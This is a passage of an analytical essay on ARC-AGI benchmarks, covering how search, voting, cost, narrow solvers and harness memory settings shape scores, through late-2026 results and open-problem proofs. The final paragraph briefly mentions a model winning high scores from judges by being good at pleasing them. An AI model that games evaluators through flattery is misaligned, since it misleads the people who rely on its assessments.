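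The solver also has to choose which candidate to submit. If the candidates are programs, it can discard any that gets a demonstration pair wrong.

Wrong candidates sometimes pass this check, as "keep the highest shape" does in the yellow-bar puzzle. Suppose wrong candidates that pass also turn up once in 1,000 tries. A solver that picks at random among the candidates that pass will then be right at most half the time. Going from 8,000 tries to 8 million won't help, because the extra tries produce passing wrong candidates as fast as right ones. If *q* is the chance of a passing wrong candidate on each try, the solver's maximum accuracy is *p*/(*p* + *q*).

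Voting can raise that ceiling. The solver runs every surviving program on the test grid and submits the most common output. This helps because correct programs all give the same output, while wrong programs often give different ones. But if most of the wrong programs make the same mistake and outnumber the correct ones, the solver will reliably submit the wrong grid.

Searching through thousands of guesses can turn a weak ability to solve the tasks into a high score, but it can't make up for having no ability at all. A random guess at a five-by-five grid has a one in 10^25 chance of being right, and making 8,000 guesses improves the odds only to about one in 10^21.

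### Eight thousand programs per puzzle

In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Ryan Greenblatt (2024) tested how far search could raise the score of GPT-4o, which scored only about 5% when it answered directly. For each puzzle, GPT-4o received the grids as images and in several text formats, along with handwritten examples of step-by-step reasoning. It then wrote about 5,000 Python programs. Greenblatt's code ran them on the demonstrations and picked the 12 most promising. GPT-4o saw the outputs of those 12 and wrote about 3,000 attempts to fix them. Finally, the code submitted the three most common test outputs among the programs that fit every demonstration.

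Greenblatt's method solved 50% of 100 puzzles from the public evaluation set, with a standard error of 5 points. Allowing two answers instead of three lowered the score only to 48%. ARC Prize reports a score of 43% for a version with 2,048 programs per puzzle. Greenblatt used over 1,000 times as much computation per puzzle as earlier entries.

Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points, roughly as expected if puzzles differ enormously in difficulty. A puzzle goes from usually unsolved to usually solved when *n* gets close to 1/*p*, so if the values of *p* are spread evenly over many powers of two, each doubling adds a similar number of solved puzzles. The number of programs needed therefore rises quickly with the score. Greenblatt estimated that his method would need about two million programs per puzzle to reach 70%.

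Letting GPT-4o revise its programs also raised the score, from 37% to 50%. Greenblatt would have needed about 100,000 programs to reach 50% by sampling alone. Better prompts let him reach 37% with about 5,000 programs, when his first, plainer prompt would have needed about 43,000. Part of the score therefore came from his six days of engineering, which a count of programs doesn't include.

Greenblatt used the result to argue against Chollet's view that language models learn nothing once their training is over. He thought one of three claims had to go:

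- Scoring 50% on these puzzles takes at least a little learning on each puzzle.
- Picking from a few thousand programs does not itself count as learning.
- Language models never learn from what is in their prompt.

Greenblatt rejected the last one. He argued that the best of 6,000 random Python programs would solve nothing, so GPT-4o must have got fairly close to the rules by looking at the demonstrations. I think he is right that the programs were far from random. But the first claim is easier to doubt than he allowed, because programs that blindly enumerated candidates had also reached up to 50% on ARC-AGI-1 without learning anything from one puzzle to the next. Greenblatt acknowledged this worry but thought it applied much less to his method.

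Either way, search raised the unchanged model's score by around 40 points. If a score is published without the number of tries, readers can infer very little from it about how well the model does in a single try.

### Six attempts or 1,024

The best-known case is OpenAI's o3. ARC Prize tested a version in December 2024, now usually called o3-preview, at two settings. ARC Prize reports these figures for the semi-private set of 100 tasks (tokens are the word fragments in which companies meter a model's output):

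| | Attempts per task | Tokens per task | Minutes per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 335,000 | 1.3 | 75.7% |
| High compute | 1,024 | 57 million | 13.8 | 87.5% |

Both settings averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt. The high-compute run made about 170 times as many attempts, with no longer reasoning in each, and scored 12 points higher, or about 1.6 points per doubling of the number of attempts.

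In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Melanie Mitchell (2024) wrote that, as she understood it, o3-preview submitted the answers it reached most often across its attempts. If so, the formula for *n* tries overstates how much search raised its score. A correct answer that the model reached once in 1,000 attempts would appear about once in the 1,024 attempts and lose to any wrong answer that appeared repeatedly. Voting can still help a model that is right on 30% of its attempts, as long as its errors are scattered enough that no single wrong answer is more common than the correct one.

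The low-compute score is hard to explain by search alone. Six attempts raise a one-in-a-thousand chance to only 0.6%, yet o3-preview solved about three quarters of the tasks, so it must have had a fairly high chance of success on each attempt. The skeptic can reply that a single attempt of 56,000 tokens has plenty of room for trying and rejecting ideas, and Chollet guessed that o3 did search in this way. But people also solve hard puzzles by trying an idea, seeing that it fails and trying a better one.

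Mitchell first wrote that solving the tasks by "brute-force compute" defeated the purpose of the test. She then changed the term to heuristic search, because a trained language model generates the attempts intelligently, but she kept the objection. ARC had attracted her because a solver should need little or no training on such puzzles, only a few demonstrations of each rule, and little computation. The winners of the 2024 competition met none of these conditions. They trained on large numbers of altered puzzles, trained again on altered copies of each test puzzle's demonstrations, and generated many candidate answers. Still, she thought it more important to find out whether o3's abstractions would carry over to variants and to other domains, which she and her colleagues later studied with ConceptARC.

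Chollet was more favourable. He wrote that the scores were not just brute force, because giving GPT-4 more computation could not have produced them. Greenblatt's estimate that reaching 70% would take two million programs broadly supports him. Chollet also took the cost seriously, though he expected prices to fall quickly. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task, and it now required reported results to include cost.

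### Three prices for the same tokens

Published estimates of the cost of o3's high-compute run range from about $3,000 to over $30,000 per task, all for the same number of tokens. OpenAI did not sell this version of o3, so ARC Prize had to assume a price, and it changed that assumption twice.

| Estimate | Price per million tokens | Six attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | about $20 | about $3,400 |
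| March 2025 | about $600 | about $200 | about $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

The first price comes from the $6,677 that ARC Prize originally reported for the low-compute run on 400 public tasks. In March 2025 the foundation switched to the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model, which was about ten times higher. *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) describes the change as a rise from about $3,000 to about $30,000. The current figure uses the price of o3-pro.

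All three are retail prices, and OpenAI's own costs may have been quite different. The ratio between the two runs doesn't depend on the price.

### Fewer attempts, and better ones

A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for $11.64 per task. Vahdati and colleagues calculate that this was 390 times cheaper than o3-preview's high-compute run. The ratio would be about 290 using o3-preview's original price and about 2,900 using its March 2025 price.

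Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the gain to fewer parallel runs rather than to better reasoning. They are right that the comparison starts from an unusually wasteful run. Compared with the low-compute run at $26, the cost fell only by about half. But the score rose by 15 points at the same time. If a model makes far fewer attempts than the high-compute run did and still scores higher, each attempt must be better, so reduced parallelism can't be the whole explanation. (Companies don't say how much parallel work goes on behind a model like GPT-5.2 Pro, so outsiders can't measure the improvement per attempt.)

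Cheaper models make the point more clearly. These are costs per task from the survey, except for the released version of o3, which comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025):

| Model | Reported | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 as released, medium effort | April 2025 | 53% | 2.9% for $2.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | not given | 37.6% for $2.20 |
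| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% for $11.64 | 54.2% for $15.72 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | by February 2026 | 84.7% for $0.17 | 33.6% for $0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | by February 2026 | 96% for $7.17 | 84.6% for $13.62 |

Gemini 3 Flash came within three points of o3-preview's high-compute score at about 1/27,000 of the price. On ARC-AGI-2, the score available for a little over $2 rose from 2.9% to 37.6% in eight months. The later result cost slightly less, so higher spending can't explain the gain.

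Spending more still raises the score for a given model or method. The company Poetiq built a loop around Gemini 3 Pro that repeatedly revised candidate programs, and reached 54% on ARC-AGI-2 for about $30 per task. Another system combined models from three companies and reached 72.9% for $38.90. Vahdati and colleagues find that, across the systems they surveyed, ten times the cost goes with about 15 more points. But newer models keep raising the score achievable at a given cost, and within months Gemini 3 Deep Think had beaten both systems for less than half the price of either.

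More reasoning doesn't always help. When ARC Prize ran the released o3 at high effort, the model often failed to return an answer, and the answers it returned sooner were more often correct. On tasks it solved at both medium and high effort, high effort mostly used more tokens to reach the same answer.

By the end of 2026, low-cost systems had nearly caught up with expensive ones. ARC Prize runs an annual competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists the competition's spending limit as $50 of computing for 120 tasks. The best entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026. If the same limit applied in both years, a score above 90% now costs at most about 42 cents per task.

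ARC-AGI-3 is still expensive, and ARC Prize puts the cost of GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness at $26,000. But the claim that models get high scores only through thousands of costly attempts is no longer true of the two puzzle versions, although it accurately described one record in December 2024.

### What people spend

It has become hard for a more careful skeptic, who compares models with people, to show that people cost less. Vahdati and colleagues estimate that a person's time costs $0.30 to $0.60 per ARC-AGI-1 task at median wages. Gemini 3 Flash costs less and scores 84.7%, above the 77% that an average online worker scored on the public evaluation tasks, though the two scores come from different sets of tasks. ARC-AGI-2 tasks take people about five minutes each, which would cost about $1.50 at the same wage. Gemini 3 Deep Think costs nine times as much, but the 2026 competition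 limit is well below the human cost.

People have a much larger advantage in energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so two minutes of thought take about 2,400 joules. Vahdati and colleagues say that AI uses six to seven orders of magnitude more energy, but this can't be right for the cheaper models in their survey. A million times 2,400 joules is about 670 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $67 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Gemini 3 Flash costs 17 cents. Even if all of that went on electricity at the same rate, the model would use only about 2,500 times as much energy as the brain. The real ratio is probably much lower, since the price also covers chips and buildings.

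It is also unclear how an energy gap would relate to intelligence. If a company moved a model to chips that used a tenth of the power, the model would give the same answers, and hardly anyone would call it ten times as intelligent. Even if Chollet's formula included energy, the gap would depend partly on hardware.

Experience does appear in the formula, but cost per task covers only the test itself and leaves out everything the model did in training. The 2025 competition winner, a team from NVIDIA called NVARC, scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 for only 20 cents per task, a figure that excludes much of the expensive computation behind the result. According to NVIDIA, elaborate reasoning wouldn't fit into Kaggle's time limit, so the team did it beforehand. It used larger models to make more than 100,000 synthetic puzzles and trained its entry on them.

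A company that trains a commercial model on millions of invented puzzles does something similar. It pays for a lot of search once and keeps the successful reasoning, so the model needs few attempts at test time. In Chollet's terms, all the relevant practice counts, even if the training cost is spread over billions of later questions and each puzzle's share is tiny. A falling price per task could even be a sign that a model has practised more.

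Falling costs don't refute this version of the argument, but nobody outside the companies can quantify it. The complaint is now that models were trained too much before the test, rather than that they try too many candidates during it. This newer complaint is close to ARC Prize's argument about overfitting to the format.

### Small systems built only for ARC

Some systems have the opposite profile. They are cheap to train and run, and they can do nothing except ARC puzzles.

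The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), while the largest language models probably have a trillion or more. Jolicoeur-Martineau's model improves a draft answer by feeding its internal state back through the same small network several times. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, nine times what GPT-4o scored without search, and 6.3% on ARC-AGI-2.

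Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined where such a score comes from. They used the copy of the model that ARC Prize had released for verification, and tested it on the 400 public evaluation tasks:

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Vote over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle | 40.00% |
| One pass on the original puzzle | 29.25% |
| Vote, with a blank or random puzzle label | 0% |

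The altered copies have different colours, orientations or positions. Voting over them added almost 11 points, so even this tiny system got about a quarter of its score from repeated tries. The recursion it is named after mattered less, since the first step alone scored 38.25% with voting and further steps added only about two points.

Roye-Azar and colleagues say the zero in the last row isn't a sign of label leakage in the usual sense, though it may look like cheating. Each puzzle has its own label, and training attaches a list of numbers to it. The researchers suggest that these numbers work like a key that retrieves a program for that puzzle, which the rest of the network carries out. If so, the label holds what the model learned from the puzzle's demonstrations, and removing it is rather like hiding the demonstrations from a person. The dependence is still a serious limit, because the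 model can't solve a new puzzle until someone creates a label for it and trains the network on its demonstrations. The study covers only one copy of the model, and other versions may behave differently.

Similar scores can cost even less. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. The 67 cents covers all of the training, which used the training puzzles and the demonstrations of the evaluation puzzles. The network was trained on no text or other kinds of problems, yet it scored 44% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

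Search can also be cheap. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), built a solver with no neural network. Guided by hand-built pattern detectors, it evolves short programs and prefers those that describe the demonstrations most compactly. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks (16 of 120) at $0.000035 per task. They chose the detectors to reflect core knowledge, so in Chollet's terms much of the score comes from priors that people supplied.

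These scores are well below those of the leading models, but specialized systems can score higher. By December 2024, a large ensemble of cheap Kaggle entries could score 81% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in the 2026 competition. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%. The winning systems run offline, so they can't send puzzles to a commercial model, and their code is public. A network with 76 million parameters, again trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

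Competition entries are not necessarily narrow. Tufa Labs, the runner-up on ARC-AGI-2, also won that year's ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%. ARC Prize describes Tufa Labs' entry for an earlier ARC-AGI-3 prize as a small open language model that played the games by writing and running Python. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test, which leaves open how much else Chen's system could do. Chen also came second in the ARC-AGI-3 contest, so at least the team's methods are not limited to static grids.

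### Whether narrow solvers discredit general ones

Vakde's network shows that a system can score 44% on ARC-AGI-1 without broad ability. If a system built purely for the benchmark can also score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, then a score that high doesn't require broad ability either. This supports the weaker of the skeptics' two claims, that a system could get a high score without general intelligence.

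The fact that search can raise a score doesn't show how GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2 gets its score, because two systems can produce the same grid by different methods. A pocket calculator can multiply without understanding anything, but this is no reason to think that a mathematician does the same.

Narrow solvers matter because, by Bayes' rule, how strongly a high score supports general intelligence depends mainly on how often a system without it would score high. Skilled engineers can build a narrow system that scores high on the benchmark, but this is rarer than one might expect. Thousands of teams entered the 2026 competitions, and only four passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. A narrow system that nobody had prepared for grid puzzles would almost never score high. For a commercial model, the probability lies somewhere between these two cases, depending on how much its training included practice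 on similar puzzles.

GPT-5.4 could often write a program for an ARC rule, repair a faulty example or invent a new one, while the Tiny Recursive Model can only produce grids. This is a good reason to think that GPT-5.4 has broader abilities, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 used them on the original puzzle, since training on enough grid puzzles could also have given it a specialized skill.

A company could measure how much training on ARC-like puzzles raises a model's score by training the same model with and without them. The closest public comparison is between two versions of o3. The preview, whose training included part of ARC-AGI-1, scored 75.7% with six attempts. The released version, which OpenAI said it had not trained directly on ARC-AGI, scored 53% at medium effort. Some of that drop may come from the lack of ARC training, but OpenAI had also changed the model, reduced the computation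 available to it and tuned it for use in products, so we can't tell how much.

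## New benchmarks and unsolved problems as tests of the skeptics' predictions

If a model solves ARC puzzles mainly because it has practised on coloured grids, its score should collapse when the format changes, while people should do about as well as before. ARC Prize has run roughly this experiment twice, by releasing ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 a year later. Scores collapsed after each release and recovered within a year.

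The collapses in scores on new ARC versions are weaker evidence for the skeptics than they look. ARC Prize wants its benchmarks to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so it looks for tasks that people can do and current models can't. As long as models lack some ability that people have, a new version will start with low scores, even if high scores on the old one reflected real ability. ARC-AGI-2 is also harder for people, who need about ten times as long per task as on ARC-AGI-1.

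The recoveries in scores are more of a problem for the skeptics, because models soon did tasks that the benchmark designers had identified as beyond the models' abilities. But scores can recover because a model has practised on the new format or because it has become more general, and the scores alone don't show which happened.

### Two collapses and two recoveries

These are some of the official scores. Where ARC-AGI-3 has two figures, the lower is from the Standard harness and the higher from the Provider Adapter.

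| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 2.9% | – |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | – |
| by February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% / 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 70.3% / 100% |

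In April 2025, o3 solved 53% of ARC-AGI-1 but only about 3% of ARC-AGI-2. More reasoning did not help, as o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, returned answers to only 11 of the 120 tasks ARC Prize gave it at high reasoning effort. Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in early 2026, but when ARC-AGI-3 came out weeks later, in March, every leading model scored below 1% on it.

Models have reached high scores faster on each new version of ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI-1 had been out for five years when o3-preview scored 75.7% on it. Gemini 3 Deep Think passed that level on ARC-AGI-2 within eleven months of its release, and GPT-6 Astra passed it on ARC-AGI-3 within six, though only with the Provider Adapter. This may be because models are getting better at unfamiliar tasks or because companies are preparing them more quickly for each new format.

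Some models recovered on the puzzles but not on the games. In ARC Prize's results, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ties with Inkling 2 Small on ARC-AGI-1 and beats it by only two points on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet 5.5 scores 72.44% and Inkling 2 Small scores 2.55%, a gap nobody could have predicted from their puzzle scores. The skeptics were right that a high puzzle score can leave a lot unmeasured, but familiarity may not explain the gap. The games also require exploration and a long memory, and the table doesn't list the harness used for each score.

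The scoring formula makes progress on ARC-AGI-3 look more sudden than it was. A model that finishes every level with twice the baseline number of actions scores only 25%. Opus 5, which scored 30%, could in principle have finished every level with 1.8 times the baseline number of actions, or played very efficiently but got stuck early in most games. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above what an ordinary person gets.

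### How models failed in May

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from the public games in May 2026. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. The team wrote down a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common kinds of failure but did not publish how often each occurred.

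The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture in the top left corner. Opus had identified the key that turned the bucket by move 4 and had observed another key apply the paint by move 6. It never combined these into a plan, and it scored zero.

Models also confused the games with familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong, and wasted actions testing rules from those games. GPT-5.5 mistook a key-combining game for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. This looks very much like Chollet's 2024 description of a model that fetches the nearest stored program and runs it. People also compare new games with old ones, but the models erred by continuing to act on the comparison when it didn't fit the game.

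In other cases, a model completed a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions, even though it wrongly treated a click as teleporting its character. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets until the run ended. Opus had used an unintended rule, like those in the ConceptARC study, except that here the next level exposed it.

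The two models went wrong in different ways. Opus settled quickly on a theory, often a false one, and pressed on with it. GPT-5.5 thought of more possibilities, including correct ones, but committed to none of them. In a game about mirrored movement it named the mirror effect, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. (GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a special mode that prompted it to explain itself, so it may not have played exactly this way in the official test.)

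### What GPT-6 Astra did with the same kind of game

Four months later, GPT-6 Astra did what the earlier models had failed to do. As it played, it wrote down its observations in its own compact notation. In one game about arms that extend and retract, it recorded the level, the rotation of a central hub and the length of each arm. It might then plan to extend arm 8 to length 3, retract arm 10 to 2 and shorten arm 8 to 1. ARC Prize had seen other models take similar notes, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

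Marcus felt vindicated by this, because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and an OpenAI product was now building them. He also complained that outsiders didn't know how the system worked, which made it hard to tell where it would fail.

Astra's method of describing the game in symbols and planning from the description works for almost any game with fixed rules, so a model that has learned it can do a great deal it was never shown. A defender of the template argument could say that Astra had only learned one more template, but the method has much more in common with the general procedure "convert, add, convert back" than with a stored recipe for Breakout.

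With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up or got stuck. The players were about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had not selected for puzzle skill.

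ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in efficiency. The foundation thought that even when a model solved a game, it would probably have to explore much more than a person. It now says this is true of brute-force methods but not of the leading models, which mostly play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

This is probably the most important failed prediction in the dispute, because action efficiency is the closest that any ARC benchmark comes to Chollet's definition of intelligence. It measures how much experience a solver needs to acquire a new skill, but it counts only experience within the game. If Astra had practised on thousands of similar games in training, the action count would leave out that practice, which Chollet's formula includes.

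People are still cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished, or between $13 and $18 per game. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, which is 19 to 27 times as much. The foundation also compares Astra's cost with that of the electricity a player's brain would use, which is well under a cent per game. But Astra's price also covers chips, buildings and OpenAI's profit, so those two figures aren't comparable.

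### What a model remembers between moves

Most of the argument about Astra's score has been about memory. The bucket game shows why.

Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol is playing and discovers on move 4 that a certain key turns the bucket. In its hidden reasoning, it concludes that the picture in the corner is the target and that it should turn the bucket to match before dipping it. In the official harness of July 2026, this reasoning disappeared as soon as the model made its move. On move 5 it would still have the earlier frames, its own actions and any brief notes that went with them, but not the plan, so it would have to work out again what the picture was for.

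Later the model lost the older frames as well, because the harness discarded the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells (64 × 64), so at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 frames. By about move 50, the history no longer included the move on which the model had discovered how to turn the bucket.

OpenAI objected that it neither trains nor sells its models this way. In ChatGPT a model keeps its earlier reasoning, and when a conversation grows too long, it continues from a summary. With these two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much. It spent less time on each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. (The 7.8% in the table is its score on the semi-private games, which are harder.)

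ARC Prize replied that it used a standard setup, without any company's special features, to keep comparisons fair. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet conceded that companies could use general settings that were available to every customer and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He admitted that allowing general settings could make companies' results harder to compare, but thought this acceptable as long as ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost.

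The foundation now publishes both kinds of score. Faisal gives these for the end of 2026, except for Claude Fable 5.2's higher score, which comes from ARC Prize's own table and was presumably obtained with the adapter:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The three models score within three points of one another with the adapter, and GPT-6.2 leads. The spread grows to 31 points with the Standard harness, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads.

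### A limit of the model or of the test

Astra's adapter accounts for less than half of its gain over GPT-5.6 Sol, though skeptics can point out that the most widely quoted comparison was unfair. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though only Astra had the adapter. With the Standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%. That increase of 55 points from one model to the next is larger than the 37 points Astra gained from the adapter.

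The adapter still has a very large effect. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", but only 62.7% without the adapter at maximum effort. If "none" really turns off hidden reasoning, the adapter had none to preserve in that run, so most of the gain must have come from how it handles the game's history.

With the Standard harness, Astra oddly did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), which also supports the idea that the problem lies in what gets carried over. The gap may arise because a model without hidden reasoning has to work through the problem in its visible notes, which the harness keeps. A model that does a little hidden reasoning may reach the same conclusions and then lose them.

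ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness supplies everything a player needs, as long as the player decides what to write down. A person who knew they would forget their thoughts after every move would soon learn to keep good notes, and a general intelligence should be able to do the same. Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% shows that a model can score fairly well this way. On this view, the gap reflects a real weakness in the models.

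OpenAI's models learned to work with their earlier thoughts in view. Their lower scores without those thoughts show a weakness in note-taking under strange conditions, and are little evidence about whether the models can learn a new game. People with severe amnesia can score normally on intelligence tests, and few would take their trouble with a long game as proof that they can't reason. Removing a model's earlier thoughts is a bit like moving the blank in a digit matrix, since it changes a condition that the model had come to rely on. The resulting drop shows that the model is less robust than its best score suggests, but not that it lacks the underlying ability.

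Results with other software support this reading. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level when run with a harness from NVIDIA, with no change to the model. Clearing every level is not the same as scoring 100%, which also requires efficiency, and such a harness may include help that Chollet would rule out. Still, the model could evidently do far more than its official July score suggested.

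When a model has tools that people lack, only part of the credit for its results should go to the model. In a further test, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

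### Practice games and closed worlds

A skeptic can accept Astra's score with either harness and still doubt that it shows general intelligence. The companies had nearly six months between the release of ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's test, and 25 public games to imitate. They could have generated many similar games and trained on them. ARC Prize thinks this happened with the grid puzzles, intentionally or not.

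This would be harder to do with games. A new grid puzzle needs only a few examples of a rule, while a new game needs mechanics, a goal and several levels that build on one another. The hidden games also differ in kind from the public ones. Outsiders can't check whether any company tried. Some evidence suggests that models can cope with games they haven't practised. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. However, the game is the sequel to a popular one, so much of it would have been familiar.

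The games are simpler than the real world. ARC Prize itself notes that they are deterministic and closed-ended. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one try is often enough to establish a rule. If a key worked only 70% of the time, a player who pressed it three times would have about a 3% chance of seeing it fail every time, and might then wrongly give up on it. In a closed-ended game, the designer sets the goal, and players can tell when they have reached it. In much of life, people have to choose their own goals and may never find out whether they chose well.

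Lukas Donkers was the first game developer to work on ARC-AGI-3. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, published before Astra, he repeated ARC Prize's warning that saturating the benchmark would not mean AGI. He added that as long as nobody had solved it, people could be very confident that AGI had not arrived.

These two statements are compatible, but together they imply that success counts for something. Let *G* mean that a model has general intelligence and *S* that it saturates the benchmark. Then:

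$$P(G) = P(G \mid S)\,P(S) + P(G \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)$$

If failure practically rules out general intelligence, the last term is close to zero, and *P*(*G* | *S*) is about *P*(*G*)/*P*(*S*). Suppose someone thought in August 2026 that the next model had a 20% chance of being generally intelligent and a 40% chance of saturating ARC-AGI-3. Once the model saturated it, they should have raised the first figure to about 50%. They could avoid this by saying that failure was never strong evidence either. The harness dispute gives them some reason to say so, but then the low scores in March were not much evidence for the skeptics' view.

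### Problems that nobody had solved

The designer of a benchmark knows its answers, and a model might have trained on something like them. Open problems in mathematics don't have this drawback, because a proof that nobody has found can't be in the training data.

Models solved, or helped to solve, several of these problems in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that if a network stays connected when any single link is cut, it has a set of closed loops that together run along every link exactly twice. In November Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Faisal also mentions a proof by OpenAI about the Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid under an external force.

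These proofs are strong evidence against the claim that language models only retrieve solutions. A defender of that claim could still argue that the models retrieve methods, and that some open problems only needed someone to try a known method from another field. That may well be true of obscure problems, but it is much less plausible for the Riemann hypothesis, on which generations of mathematicians had tried every standard technique. A proof of it has to combine known steps in a way nobody had before, and human mathematicians also build their proofs from known steps.

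The results are also relevant to the argument about search. A program can disprove a conjecture by checking millions of candidates until it finds a counterexample, but this method can't prove the Riemann hypothesis, which covers infinitely many cases.

Search at a higher level may still matter, because a model can try many arguments and discard those that fail. According to Faisal, ARC Prize thinks the leading models can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalized them. It also thinks the proofs depend on the same abilities as success on ARC-AGI-3, which are working out goals, planning, memory and exploration. If that is right, high scores on the games reflect abilities useful well beyond them.

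This evidence fits ARC Prize's claim that reasoning remains tied to knowledge better than it fits the retrieval claim. The Riemann hypothesis has an enormous literature, so a model would know a great deal about it. Mathematics also has a reliable way to check answers, which ARC Prize considers the other requirement. Its account would therefore predict the proofs, so they can't refute it. A better test would compare how often models solve equally hard problems with large and small literatures.

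It is also unclear how much of the Riemann proof was Alpöge's work and how much was Claude's. Someone who chooses the approach, notices which partial results matter and asks the right next question may supply much of the intelligence, as Thomas Evans did for his program ANALOGY.

### Work without an answer key

Checkable answers help a model in several ways unrelated to its intelligence. In training, a company can reward correct answers millions of times. At test time, the model can reject its own failed attempts. Readers of the results then see mostly successes. A model that solved only one open problem in ten would be very useful to a mathematician if a proof checker discarded its failures. A government that asked the same model for an economic policy would have no such checker, so even if one suggestion in ten were brilliant, it would have to work out which one.

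Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. When Astra came out, Marcus similarly guessed that it would do best where answers can be verified and have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

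Broader tests of Astra give the skeptics some support. Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced, TNW reports. It made up false answers much less often and did better at long knowledge work, but did worse on a benchmark that weights tasks by their economic value, on customer support for a bank, and on reasoning over long texts. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 therefore came with no overall improvement on this index. If the games measured something close to general intelligence, we would expect the index score to have risen at least modestly. A single index is a rough guide, though, and Artificial Analysis replaced this version with a harder one the next day.

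None of this shows that models are bad at open-ended work. There is no agreed way to score such work, so it is hard to train models on it or to measure how well they do. Judges may give a model a low score because of their own taste, or a high one because it is good at pleasing them.

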